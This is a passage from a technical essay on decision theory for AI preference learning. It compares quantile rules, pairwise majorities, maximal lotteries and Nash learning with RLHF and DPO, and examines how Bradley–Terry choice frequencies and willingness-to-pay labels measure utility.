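The number of draws needed to approximate the exponential policy rises steeply as λ falls. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that the exponential policy's KL divergence from soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 with this bound takes 28 draws at λ = 1 and about 550,000 at λ = 0.1.

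## Ranking lotteries by quantiles and by pairwise majorities

Win rate is an average of utilities, where each output's utility is its percentile under the reference model. Some rules compare lotteries without averaging utilities. Any ranking of lotteries that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms can be written as a ranking by average utility, so a rule that can't be written this way violates at least one axiom.

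### Comparing lotteries by their medians

*Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek 2010) studies people who judge a lottery by one of its quantiles instead of its average. The best-known quantile is the median. If we add up the outputs' probabilities from worst output to best, the median is the output at which the total first reaches one half.

A gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C has a median of A, because C's probability is below one half. If B is certain, the median is B. A developer who maximises the median therefore prefers the gamble on both scales, H and L. Under expected utility, the choice depends on the scale, because the gamble has a value of 1.8 on both, while B has a value of 2 on H and 1 on L.

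The median rule violates independence. Suppose a fault makes the system produce C 40% of the time, whichever policy the developer picks. The gamble becomes (0.36, 0, 0.64), with a median of C, and B for certain becomes (0, 0.6, 0.4), with a median of B. The developer now prefers the second option, although the fault affects both in the same way.

The rule also violates continuity for the three outputs. The median of a gamble between A and C is A if the chance of A is above one half, and C otherwise. It is never B, so no such gamble is exactly as good as B.

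### One number for every middle output

Other quantile rules use a level τ between 0 and 1 in place of one half. A developer with level τ prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B whenever the chance of A is above 1 − τ. An expected-utility developer prefers the gamble whenever that chance is above u(B), with utility scaled so that u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 1. The two developers therefore have the same threshold in this comparison when 1 − τ = u(B).

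With a thousand outputs, expected utility needs 998 numbers besides the order, but a quantile maximiser still needs only τ. The same threshold applies to every output between the best and the worst. Suppose "366 days" ranks just below A, and the developer thinks the two are almost equally good. A median maximiser would still give up a guaranteed "366 days" for the gamble with a 40% chance of a wrong answer, just as they would give up a guaranteed B.

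The ranking of the outputs doesn't determine τ. The table gives the quantiles of the six policies compared earlier.

| Policy (A, B, C) | τ = 0.15 | τ = 0.35 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | B | B | B |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | B | B | A |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | C | A | A |
| (0, 1, 0) | B | B | B |
| Reference model | C | B | B |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | C | C | C |

At τ = 0.35, the policy (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) is the best of the six, but at τ = 0.15 it ties for last. Rostek shows that a lower τ means more aversion to downside risk. At τ = 0 the developer looks only at the worst output that could occur, and at τ = 1 only at the best. So two developers with the same ranking of outputs can still want different policies, but only because they differ in τ, their attitude to risk, and not because of the spacing of the outputs.

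### Why quantiles are special

Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, characterises quantiles by three conditions on a rule that gives each lottery a value. First, a lottery that dominates another must not get a lower value. Second, the rule must be upper semicontinuous, which is a technical form of continuity. Third, an increasing transformation of the outcomes' scores must transform the lottery's value in the same way, a condition called ordinal covariance. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021), in *One axiom to rule them all*, need only one condition, a variant of ordinal covariance that covers increasing transformations with certain jumps.

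The 60–40 gamble between A and C shows how restrictive ordinal covariance is. Suppose a rule gives the gamble its average score, 1.8. Squaring every score and dividing by 3 leaves A at 3 and C at 0, so the gamble is unchanged and its value must still be 1.8. But ordinal covariance requires the value to become 1.8²/3, or 1.08. Every value except 3 and 0 leads to the same contradiction under some transformation, so the gamble must be worth exactly as much as A or exactly as much as C. Raising the chance of A can't lower the value, so the value must switch from C's to A's at some threshold. The threshold is the same for any two outputs, because some increasing transformation turns their scores into 3 and 0.

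Rostek's axioms start from preferences between options rather than from values. The central axiom implies that each option has a typical result, and that only this result affects the option's rank. The rank stays the same if the better results are replaced with others at least as good as the typical one, or the worse results with others no better than it. For example, the reference model has a median of B, so a median maximiser would rank it the same if its wrong answers changed from 365 to a dangerous falsehood.

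This insensitivity is useful when the extreme scores are mistakes. If a learned reward model gives one rare response a score of 1,000, the average may rise a lot, but the median barely changes. Rostek also recommends quantiles for outcomes that come only in ranked categories, such as letter grades, and advises against them when the spread of outcomes matters.

Quantiles are less useful for setting exact probabilities, because they create so many ties. Under a KL budget of ln 1.5, every permitted policy that produces A more than half the time has a median of A, so the rule ties them all. A KL penalty would break these ties, but it makes the spacing between scores matter again. The smallest change that raises the reference model's median to A makes A slightly more likely than one half and splits the rest equally. Its divergence is about 0.059, so with β = 20 the penalty is about 1.18. The median's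 score rises by less than this penalty on scale H (from 2 to 3) and by more on scale L (from 1 to 3).

### Which lottery more often gives the better result

Another way to compare two lotteries is to draw one output from each and ask which lottery is more likely to give the better one. This compares the lotteries directly with each other, whereas win rate compares each with a fixed reference model. It needs only the ranking of the outputs, not utilities or τ.

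Suppose the system can produce nine outputs, numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). The first of three lotteries gives equal probabilities to outputs 2, 4 and 9, the second to 1, 6 and 8, and the third to 3, 5 and 7. Any two of these lotteries produce nine equally likely pairs of outputs.

| Comparison | Pairs in which the first lottery gives the better output | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| {2, 4, 9} against {1, 6, 8} | 2 beats 1; 4 beats 1; 9 beats 1, 6 and 8 | 5/9 |
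| {1, 6, 8} against {3, 5, 7} | 6 beats 3 and 5; 8 beats 3, 5 and 7 | 5/9 |
| {3, 5, 7} against {2, 4, 9} | 3 beats 2; 5 beats 2 and 4; 7 beats 2 and 4 | 5/9 |

Each lottery beats the next, and the last beats the first. The rule violates transitivity, so a developer who followed it would be open to the money pump. No utility scale could produce this cycle, because expected utilities are numbers and "greater than" is transitive for numbers. If the outputs are evenly spaced in utility, the three lotteries have the same expected utility.

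The cycle also leads to a violation of independence. Although {2, 4, 9} beats {1, 6, 8}, mixing each half and half with {3, 5, 7} reverses the preference. When the two mixtures are compared, {2, 4, 9} faces {1, 6, 8} a quarter of the time and tends to win. In another quarter {2, 4, 9} faces {3, 5, 7} and tends to lose, and in another {3, 5, 7} faces {1, 6, 8} and tends to lose. In the last quarter {3, 5, 7} faces itself, which favors neither mixture. On balance, the mixture with {1, 6, 8} wins.

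### Comparing results case by case

So far the two outputs came from separate draws. But two systems could also use the same random number, so that the developer can compare what each would do in each case. Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, give an example with three equally likely cases. With the leap-year outputs, it looks like this:

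| Random number | First system | Second system | Third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The first system does better than the second in two of the three cases, the second does better than the third in two, and the third does better than the first in two. But all three systems are the same lottery, which gives each output a probability of 1/3. The comparison depends on which outputs the systems give in the same case, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's developer considers only the final probabilities.

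Case-by-case comparison can favour a dominated lottery. Suppose the second system gave an answer better than A on random number 3. The second system's lottery would then dominate the first's, but the first system would still give the better answer on numbers 1 and 2.

Dubois, Fargier and Perny (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, call the underlying condition ordinal invariance. It holds if the preference between two options depends only on which gives the better result in each case. Fargier and Perny show that, given some mild further conditions, only one type of rule satisfies it. Under such a rule, the developer chooses the option for which the cases in which it gives the better result are jointly more likely.

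Bouyssou and Pirlot (2005), in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, call this rule likely dominance. They prove that it always satisfies the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of independence. This principle says that cases where two options give the same result don't affect the choice between them. But the rule can violate transitivity, and also completeness if some sets of cases can't be ranked by likelihood. Bouyssou and Pirlot attribute its peculiarities to how little it distinguishes between differences in preference. Under the rule, a system gains as much from giving A where its rival gives B as from giving A where its rival gives C.

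Fargier and Perny prove that, if there are at least three grades of outcome, very few rules satisfy ordinal invariance and also give transitive preferences. Under any such rule, there is a fixed set of cases such that an option is strictly preferred if it does better in all of them, whatever happens in the other cases. If one option does better in some cases in the set and the other does better in others, neither is strictly preferred. If the developer also wants to rank every pair of options, the cases must form a strict hierarchy, in which each case counts only if the options tie in every case above it.

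Both possibilities are unattractive for the leap-year system. If the three random numbers are equally likely and count equally, the deciding set contains all three, so the developer can't say whether a system that produces A on 1 and 2 and C on 3 is better or worse than one that always produces B. If instead number 1 has a probability of 0.6 and is the only one in the deciding set, a system that produces A on 1 and C otherwise ranks above one that produces B on 1 and A otherwise, even though the first is wrong 40% of the time and the second is never wrong.

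Dubois, Fargier, Perny and Prade reach the same conclusion in *Qualitative decision theory*. They find that ordinal invariance conflicts with representing uncertainty by probabilities, and that the rules it permits are sometimes indecisive and sometimes overconfident, although the principles behind them look sound. They compare the difficulty to the paradoxes of voting, with cases corresponding to voters.

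Fargier and Perny suggest weakening the condition so that the comparison can involve outcomes other than the two that the options give. For instance, a developer could use a counterpart of first-order stochastic dominance, which is transitive but leaves many pairs unranked. A developer could also fix a target and compare the chances of meeting it. With probabilities, this second rule ranks all lotteries and satisfies all four axioms, because it is expected utility with a score of 1 for outputs that meet the target and 0 for the others. The position of B then depends on the target, since B is as good as A if the target is a right answer and as bad as C if the target is A.

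### Maximal lotteries

Majorities among people can cycle in the same way. Suppose a system has to choose one of three bedtime stories, again labelled A, B and C, and the choice is a matter of taste. 25% of users rank the stories A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 35% rank them C, A, B.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 0.2 |
| B against C | 65% | 0.3 |
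| C against A | 75% | 0.5 |

The margin is the share who prefer the first story minus the share who prefer the second. If the system always tells the same story, there is another story that a majority would rather hear.

Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984 proposed solving this problem with a lottery. In a two-player game, each player names a story and receives a payoff equal to the margin by which users prefer that player's story to the other's. A maximal lottery is an optimal mixed strategy in this game, so its expected margin against every other lottery is zero or more. Such a lottery always exists for finitely many outputs, even when the majorities cycle.

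In the example, the maximal lottery is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), so each story gets a probability equal to the margin between the other two. To check it, suppose the opponent always names A. The lottery ties when it also picks A, loses by 0.2 when it picks B and wins by 0.5 when it picks C. The expected margin is

0.5 · (−0.2) + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0

The same calculation against B gives 0.3 · 0.2 − 0.2 · 0.3 = 0, and against C it gives −0.3 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0. No single story beats the lottery, so no mixture of stories does either.

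These probabilities depend only on how many people hold each ranking. If the 25% who rank A first cared ten times as much as everybody else, the margins and the lottery would stay the same. The rule doesn't use anyone's u(B), so it treats H and L the same.

The maximal-lottery rule also gives a single developer no reason to randomise. If only one person's strict ranking counts, every margin is 1 or −1 and the top output beats every other, so the maximal lottery always produces it. Comparing two lotteries by expected margin then means comparing how often each gives the better result. The cycle among the nine-output lotteries doesn't matter if the developer is allowed to always produce output 9, since no lottery beats that. If the developer could use only the three lotteries in the cycle and their mixtures, the rule would mix the three equally.

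### The case for maximal lotteries in training

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues that maximal lotteries suit language models better than the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons and then trains the language model to score highly on it. The paper cites a result from Siththaranjan and others that the fitted rewards rank outputs as a Borda count would. In a Borda count, each voter gives an output one point for every output they rank below it.

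In their example, two of five people rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. With two points for each first place and one for each second, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. RLHF with a negligible KL penalty would therefore train the system to answer red, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours. When a majority prefers one option to each of the others, a maximal lottery always gives that option for certain, so here it gives blue.

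The Borda winner also depends on green, which nobody ranks first. If green is removed, blue beats red by 3 points to 2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a serious defect, because adding an irrelevant option shouldn't change how the system ranks two others. They cite a proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies suitable versions of Arrow's conditions for combining individual rankings.

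The bedtime stories show how far the two methods can diverge. On average, users rank 1.10 stories below C, 1.05 below B and 0.85 below A. The Borda count therefore selects C, but the maximal lottery gives C the lowest probability of the three. If the three rankings were equally common, all the stories would tie in the Borda count, and the maximal lottery would give each a probability of one third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect that chance events in training would push an RLHF model towards one of the tied stories.

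Their argument is strongest where users disagree and no answer is better for everyone. It is weaker in the colour example, where red is nobody's last choice and blue is the last choice of two of the five people. The rankings in that example don't determine which answer is better on average. Red is better if those two can't stand blue and the other three barely distinguish it from red, but blue is better if the other three care as much as the first two.

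### Nash learning with a limit on departure

A language model has too many possible outputs for anyone to write out the game. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and others proposed in 2023, instead trains a policy towards the game's solution, which is a policy whose outputs people prefer, on average, at least as often as those of any rival policy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method and its variants approximate maximal lotteries, and report that in controlled experiments it followed majority preferences more robustly than standard RLHF.

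In practice, both the policy and its rivals must stay close to the reference model, which can make the optimal policy random even when everyone agrees. For example, if a single annotator always prefers A to B to C among the leap-year outputs, and the policy and its rival each have a KL budget of ln 1.5, the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.770, 0.139 and 0.091. These probabilities are the same whether the annotator has H or L in mind.

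The budget forces a trade-off between more of A and less of C, so something must determine where B sits between them. At the solution, no policy within the budget has a higher win rate against the trained policy than the trained policy itself. The chance of winning against this policy, with a tie counted as half a win, is about 61% for A, 16% for B and 5% for C. This places B only 20% of the way from C to A, compared with 50% for win rate against the uniform reference model. The trained policy mostly produces A, which beats B as surely as it beats C, so replacing a C with a B raises the win rate less.

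For a developer with scale H, this policy has an expected utility of 2.59, although 2.66 is possible under the same budget. For a developer with scale L, the loss is less than 0.01.

### How much utility head counts can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large such losses can get when users differ. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, while a distortion of 4 means it may achieve only a quarter of it.

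In the model used by Gölz and colleagues, each user gives every output a utility between 0 and 1. A user prefers x to y with probability σ(s · [u(x) − u(y)]), where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and s measures how consistent the choices are. (They write β for s, but this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) With s = 5, a user picks the better output 99.3% of the time if the utilities differ by 1, and 73% of the time if they differ by 0.2.

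The analysis treats one prompt at a time and assumes the trained system can adopt any probabilities within the KL limit. It also lets the number of users grow without bound, so the distortion isn't due to a shortage of data.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, and 10% of users get a utility of 1 from one of them, A, and 0 from the rest. The other 90% get 0 from A and 0.044 from each of the others. With s = 5, when A is compared with another answer, the first group nearly always chooses A and the second group chooses it about 44.5% of the time, so A is chosen in half of these comparisons overall. Users are also evenly split between any two of the other answers, so if each user makes only one comparison, the data look exactly as they would if everyone were indifferent.

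The loved answer has an average utility of 0.1, and each of the others has about 0.04. Any method has to give some answer a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and that may be the loved one. Its average utility is then about 0.04, for a distortion of about 2.5. This is close to the general lower bound that Gölz and colleagues prove,

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is 2.53 at s = 5. If users make several comparisons each, the bound still applies to methods that satisfy a relaxed version of a common voting condition, which include RLHF and Nash learning.

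| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least about s/2 | at least about s/2 |
| Nash learning | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about s, at most of order s² | at least exponential in s, and in some cases unbounded |

The entries are approximations for large s. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the system on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and Gölz and colleagues show that it is equivalent to RLHF in this setting. The exponential figure applies when the two outputs in each comparison are drawn independently. If they are correlated, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed s. Nash learning's guarantee holds for any way of drawing the pairs, any reference model and any KL limit.

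These are worst cases, so they don't show that RLHF does badly with real users. But they give a reason to prefer Nash learning even if one doesn't value majority rule for its own sake. Ignoring the intensity of preferences lowers the average utility it achieves, but no method that uses only one comparison per user can guarantee a substantially better average.

Distortion relies on more than cardinal utility. Averaging over users requires their utilities to be comparable, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't establish. Dividing one average by another also requires a meaningful zero. If every user in the example with 1,000 answers got one extra unit of utility from any answer, every comparison would stay the same, but the ratio of the two averages would fall from about 2.5 to 1.1/1.04, or about 1.06.

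The bounds grow with s because a more consistent chooser reveals less about the strength of their preferences. Someone who always picks the better of two answers does so whether the difference is large or tiny. With a lower s, choices between nearly equal answers split almost evenly while strong preferences still produce lopsided choices, so the frequencies contain some of the information that a ranking leaves out.

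## Measuring the scale from choice frequencies and from willingness to pay

If we can tell how far apart two answers are from how often annotators waver between them, developers could use the comparisons they already collect to work out where B falls between C and A, without asking anyone about lotteries.

### Utility from inconsistent choices

People who face the same two options twice don't always choose the same one. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, tried to measure utility from this inconsistency. Write P(x, y) for the probability that a person picks x when offered x and y. In their sense, u is a utility function if

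P(w, x) ≥ P(y, z) exactly when u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z)

A person picks the better option more reliably when the gap in utility is larger, so the gap can be measured from how often they pick it. Psychologists since Fechner have measured sensations in the same way, by counting how often people notice a difference.

Gérard Debreu proved in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) that such a function exists under three conditions. As Davidson and Marschak state them, the first is the quadruple condition, which says that if the person picks w over x at least as often as y over z, they also pick w over y at least as often as x over z. This must hold if such a function exists, because u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z) rearranges to u(w) − u(y) ≥ u(x) − u(z). The second condition, which rules out gaps, is that if one option beats option a with probability at least q, and another does so with probability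 at most q, then some option beats a with probability exactly q. The third is that P(x, z) depends continuously on P(x, y) and P(y, z). The resulting scale is unique except for its zero and its unit, so it is cardinal.

The second condition matters because three outputs are too few to determine B's score. Comparing P(A, B) with P(B, C) shows only whether B lies above or below the midpoint between C and A. With many answers of intermediate quality, a developer could find one that loses to A exactly as often as it beats C, and score it 1/2. An answer halfway between that one and A gets 3/4. Annotators with scale H in mind would usually pick B over the 1/2 answer and the 3/4 answer over B, which places B between the two scores. Further halving would bring the estimate closer to 2/3. The earlier procedure reached the same number by comparing B with lotteries, while this one compares only sure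 outputs.

### From 73% to a gap of one

The Bradley–Terry model, which developers normally use to fit rewards to comparisons, doesn't need the intermediate answers because it assumes that the logistic curve σ links gaps to probabilities. Solving for the gap gives

u(x) − u(y) = ln [ P(x, y) / P(y, x) ]

An output that wins half its comparisons with another has the same score. One that wins 73% of them is ahead by 1, and one that wins 88% is ahead by 2. For the leap-year outputs, the model implies these frequencies:

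| Comparison | Scale H | Scale L |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 88% |
| B over C | 88% | 73% |
| A over C | 95% | 95% |

The majorities are the same on both scales but the frequencies differ, so enough repeated comparisons would tell H from L.

This reverses the order of von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument, in which a developer needs a judgment about lotteries before choosing probabilities. The probabilities of human choices come first here, and the scale only summarises them. A trainer can skip the scale altogether in one case, when the reference probabilities are equal and β = 1. The exponential policy on scale H then makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B, and annotators also pick A over B about 2.7 times as often as B over A. The policy's odds match the annotators' odds for the other two pairs too, so a trainer could arrive at (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) by copying the annotators' odds,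 without anyone judging how much better A is than B.

The reason to want that policy is less clear. The system sometimes answers 365 because annotators sometimes pick 365 over 366. An annotator who considers those choices mistakes has no reason to want the system to reproduce them. The frequencies are a good guide to choosing lotteries only if they also show which gambles the developer would accept.

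### Reliability is not importance

Whitfill and Slocum argue that choice frequencies often don't measure the size of utility differences. Suppose two answers differ only in an obvious spelling error, while in a second pair one answer gives sound medical advice and the other gives dangerous advice. The better answer wins nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same size. Davidson and Marschak had already noticed this problem in choices between sums of money. People always choose 6 cents over 5 cents and $5,000 over nothing, but the two gaps in utility are obviously not equal. Davidson and Marschak therefore restricted the theory to pairs in which neither option always wins.

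The restriction doesn't remove the problem, because reliability also depends on what annotators know. Suppose every annotator can see that B is clumsy, so A beats B 95% of the time, but many are unsure how long a leap year is, so B beats C only 70% of the time. The fitted gaps are 2.94 and 0.85, which puts B 22% of the way from C to A, lower than on scale L. Yet every annotator might think a wrong answer is far worse than a clumsy one.

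Similarity between options also affects choice frequencies. Baccelli and Mongin retell a counterexample that Leonard Savage put to Duncan Luce. A boy slightly prefers a pony to an ordinary bicycle, and slightly prefers a better bicycle to the pony, but he always picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If a slight preference means choosing the preferred option 55% of the time, each of the first two gaps is about 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The gaps add up to 0.4, so the model predicts that he will pick the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 60% of the time.

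Debreu's theorem leaves the shape of the curve open, so a steep enough curve would fit these three choices. But no curve fits if we add a pony with a better saddle. The boy always prefers this pony to the plain one, which he slightly prefers to the ordinary bicycle. Any utility scale of this type then implies that he always picks the better-saddled pony over the ordinary bicycle. He would probably still waver between them, because a better saddle doesn't settle whether he wants a pony or a bicycle.

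Patrick Suppes read choice probabilities as evidence of utility differences. Baccelli and Mongin accept the probabilities as data about choice but reject the inference to strengths of preference. Neither the axioms of stochastic choice nor those of von Neumann and Morgenstern refer to such strengths. Theorists also developed stochastic choice to describe people who have no stable ranking or who make errors in acting on one, and Baccelli and Mongin think it would be strange to credit such people with a precise ordering of preference differences.

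The annotators' errors also set the unit of the Bradley–Terry scale. If annotators become more consistent, so that every fitted gap doubles, a system trained with the same β moves further from the reference model, even if the annotators are only better rested and their preferences are no stronger.

### One label per pair

Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, and one label isn't enough to estimate a frequency. Suppose a developer has one label for each pair of leap-year outputs, and all three agree with the ranking. On scale H the probability of this result is 0.73 · 0.88 · 0.95, or about 0.61. Scale L swaps the first two factors, which leaves the product unchanged, so the labels don't favor either scale. With 100 independent labels for A against B, we would expect A to win 73 times on H and 88 times on L, a difference well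 beyond random variation.

A developer also can't estimate choice probabilities simply by asking one person the same question 100 times. In a pilot study, Davidson and Marschak found that participants choosing between two wagers with the same average payoff almost always repeated their first choice, seemingly because they remembered it. Repeating pairs would have made nearly every estimated probability 0 or 1, so the main experiment, with 17 students, never offered the same pair twice.

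With a longer interval, the answers change more. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, and favoured the same side in 68.0% of cases. If a person picks one side with probability p on each occasion, their two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% would correspond to p = 0.8, so about one label in five would go against the person's own usual choice. (This is a rough figure, since pairs differ and a participant could also call the two responses about equal.)

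If 100 people are asked once each, a 73% share for A may mean that everyone wavers, or that 73% firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. The Bradley–Terry gap is 1 in both cases.

### What a defender of Bradley–Terry can answer

A reward model learns from thousands of pairs with similar features, so single labels on many pairs can partly substitute for repeated labels on one. If annotators favour concise answers in 73% of otherwise similar pairs, the model can learn a reward gap of about 1 for concision, even though each pair was labelled only once. This answers the complaint about single labels, provided that the model groups the right pairs together, but it doesn't show that the gap measures importance.

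The defender can also reply that the scores are fitted to all the comparisons at once. Between dangerous and sound medical advice there are many intermediate answers, such as incomplete or vague advice. If the better answer wins 88% of the time at each of five steps, the gaps add up to 10. A spelling correction has no steps in between, so its gap may stay near 5. Fitting the scores jointly therefore gives different gaps to some pairs that look alike when each is fitted alone. But the total still measures how many differences annotators can detect, and an answer can improve in many noticeable but trivial ways.

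Reliability and strength seem to go together. Among the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had first called one response "much better" favoured it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had first called it "slightly better". The difference could be due to chance in samples this small, but it is in the direction the defender needs.

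Response times may add to what choices reveal, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by speed only within groups, such as one annotator's own answers, because some annotators are faster than others. It then fits utilities so that the preferred response has the higher score and faster choices have larger gaps. In simulations with known utilities, it matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61–83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that response times are noisy and also depend on the difficulty of the task. A quick choice can also reflect an obvious difference rather than an important one, so the spelling error remains a problem.

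Checking the frequencies against lotteries would be a stronger defence. Davidson and Marschak state a condition, here called the even-chance quadruple condition, under which the two methods must agree. Under this condition, the person picks a over b at least as often as c over d exactly when they pick a over a coin toss between b and c at least as often as they pick that coin toss over d. Davidson and Marschak derive from this that P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when the person picks a coin toss between a and d over one between b and c at least half the time.

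For the leap-year outputs, this means that annotators pick A over B at least as often as B over C if and only if they pick a coin toss between A and C over getting B for sure at least half the time. The annotators who were unsure about leap years would fail this test if they prefer B to the coin toss. For annotators who pass, the frequencies correctly show whether B is above or below the midpoint. A defender can therefore establish that frequencies measure the right scale for some group of people and outputs, but only by asking those people about lotteries.

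### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum's Theorem 4.1 shows that comparisons alone can't always identify the most preferred model. The theorem does not consider choice frequencies. It assumes that each label correctly records which of two responses the developer prefers, and it holds for any number of labels.

The earlier example with questions about the year and February shows how the proof works. Suppose two developers both have scale H for the year. One values the step from 28 to 29 at 1.5 and prefers a model that answers B and 29. The other values it at 0.75 and prefers a model that answers A and 28. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm returns the same model to both and fails one of them.

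Neither model in this proof samples anything. The two developers agree about every lottery on a single prompt, because halving the February rewards only changes their unit. So measuring a complete von Neumann–Morgenstern scale separately for each prompt wouldn't help the algorithm either, because it would still lack an exchange rate between the units of different prompts.

The claim about sampling needs a different pair of models. Suppose there is only the question about the year, and the feasible policies are B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. A developer with H prefers B for certain and a developer with L prefers the coin toss, but both rank the outputs identically. The proof works in the same way, with the position of B as the missing number. The published theorem and the claim about sampling therefore have the same logical form, but different information is missing from the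 data in each case.

A defender of Bradley–Terry can reply that the theorem assumes labels without errors, while their method gets its information from those errors. If labels are noisy, the two developers might choose 29 over 28 with different frequencies. The two sides would still disagree about whether those frequencies reflect how much each developer cares about February.

Trade-offs between prompts seem to arise in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a training run with DPO, which learns directly from comparisons. The loss rose on 27% of the held-out comparisons while the average loss fell.

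### Asking for amounts of money

A developer can also ask labelers for the gaps directly instead of inferring them from errors. Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The reward model's score differences are then fitted to these amounts by least squares. If a labeler would pay $2 to move from C to B, $1 to move from B to A and $1.50 to move from 28 to 29, the result is scale H with a February step of 1.5. The dollar amounts determine both the position of B and how gaps on one prompt compare with gaps on another. By Theorem 4.2, with enough such data, maximising the average fitted reward finds the most preferred feasible model.

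The theorem requires utility to be linear in money and separate from the quality of the response. Suppose someone's utility from money is the square root of the amount they have left, and that, starting with $3 each time, they would pay $2 to move from C to B and $1 to move from B to A. B is then actually 70% of the way from C to A, not the 67% implied by the payments. They would pay only about $2.53 to move directly from C to A, which is less than the $3 total for the two steps. A researcher could test the assumption by looking for this kind of mismatch.

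In 1955, Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed using payments to measure utility differences. Baccelli and Mongin add that the method needs continuity, so that some amount of money exactly makes up for each difference. If a developer would not accept a dangerous answer for any sum, no finite payment can measure that difference.

Linearity also links willingness to pay to choices between lotteries, because someone whose utility is linear in money values a gamble over dollars at its average payoff. But Carla, the developer who feels that B is halfway between C and A and dislikes gambling with correctness, might offer the same amount to move from C to B as from B to A. A scale fitted to those payments would put B at 1/2 instead of the 2/3 that describes her choices between lotteries.

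The dataset contains over 25,000 judgments from five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelance labelers. They reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis to argue that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly, but it didn't cover chatbot answers. Some questions used a reference improvement as the unit instead of money, and the dataset combines both kinds. On a small set of shared examples, labelers agreed about 67% of the time. Dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation puts the labelers on a common scale, but only by convention, since the axioms provide no basis for comparing one person's utility with another's.

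Whitfill and Slocum also use the amounts as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because the amounts cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic curve would predict. This is weak evidence, since the model's logistic curve describes repeated choices on one pair, and the amounts come from thousands of different pairs. A more informative result is that a model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 55.92% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. So the amounts contain information that the fitted choices miss, although predicting held-out amounts doesn't show that the amounts measure the right thing.

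### Three experiments with willingness to pay

The training method in these experiments, CDPO, is a version of DPO that fits the amounts instead of only the direction of each preference.

In their first experiment, Whitfill and Slocum made the models simple enough for people to compare whole models directly. Two models differed on only three prompts, and each method chose how much weight to give each model. Labelers gave choices and willingness-to-pay amounts for the individual prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. A method succeeded if it put more weight on the preferred model.

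| Method | All cases (N = 401) | Cases where the methods disagreed (N = 48) |
|---|---|---|
| CDPO | 90.27% | 91.67% |
| DPO | 83.29% | 33.33% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because a tie between the models counts as a success for both methods. The percentages imply 12 ties, 32 cases in which only CDPO was right and 4 in which only DPO was right. This result is the most direct evidence that the amounts help with trade-offs between prompts. However, the reported standard errors match those for 401 independent cases, but a small group of labelers supplied the cases, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that had given promising results, which makes a lucky success more likely. The mixtures don't test sampling, since the experiment measured only which of the two models got more weight.

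In the second experiment, a reward model stood in for the developer's true preferences. CDPO received the exact difference in reward between two responses, while DPO received only which one scored higher. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The labels had no errors, so the experiment measures the benefit of perfect cardinal data rather than that of five people's hypothetical payments.

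The third experiment used those payments to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. CDPO produced the preferred response about as often as DPO (51.6% against 51.1%), but did better when each case counted in proportion to the amount (56.7% against 52.8%). DPO did better on questions of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%, and CDPO on questions of substance, by 47.2% to 44.8%. This is the pattern one would expect if CDPO concentrates on the differences that labelers would pay most for. The size of the advantage depends heavily on β:

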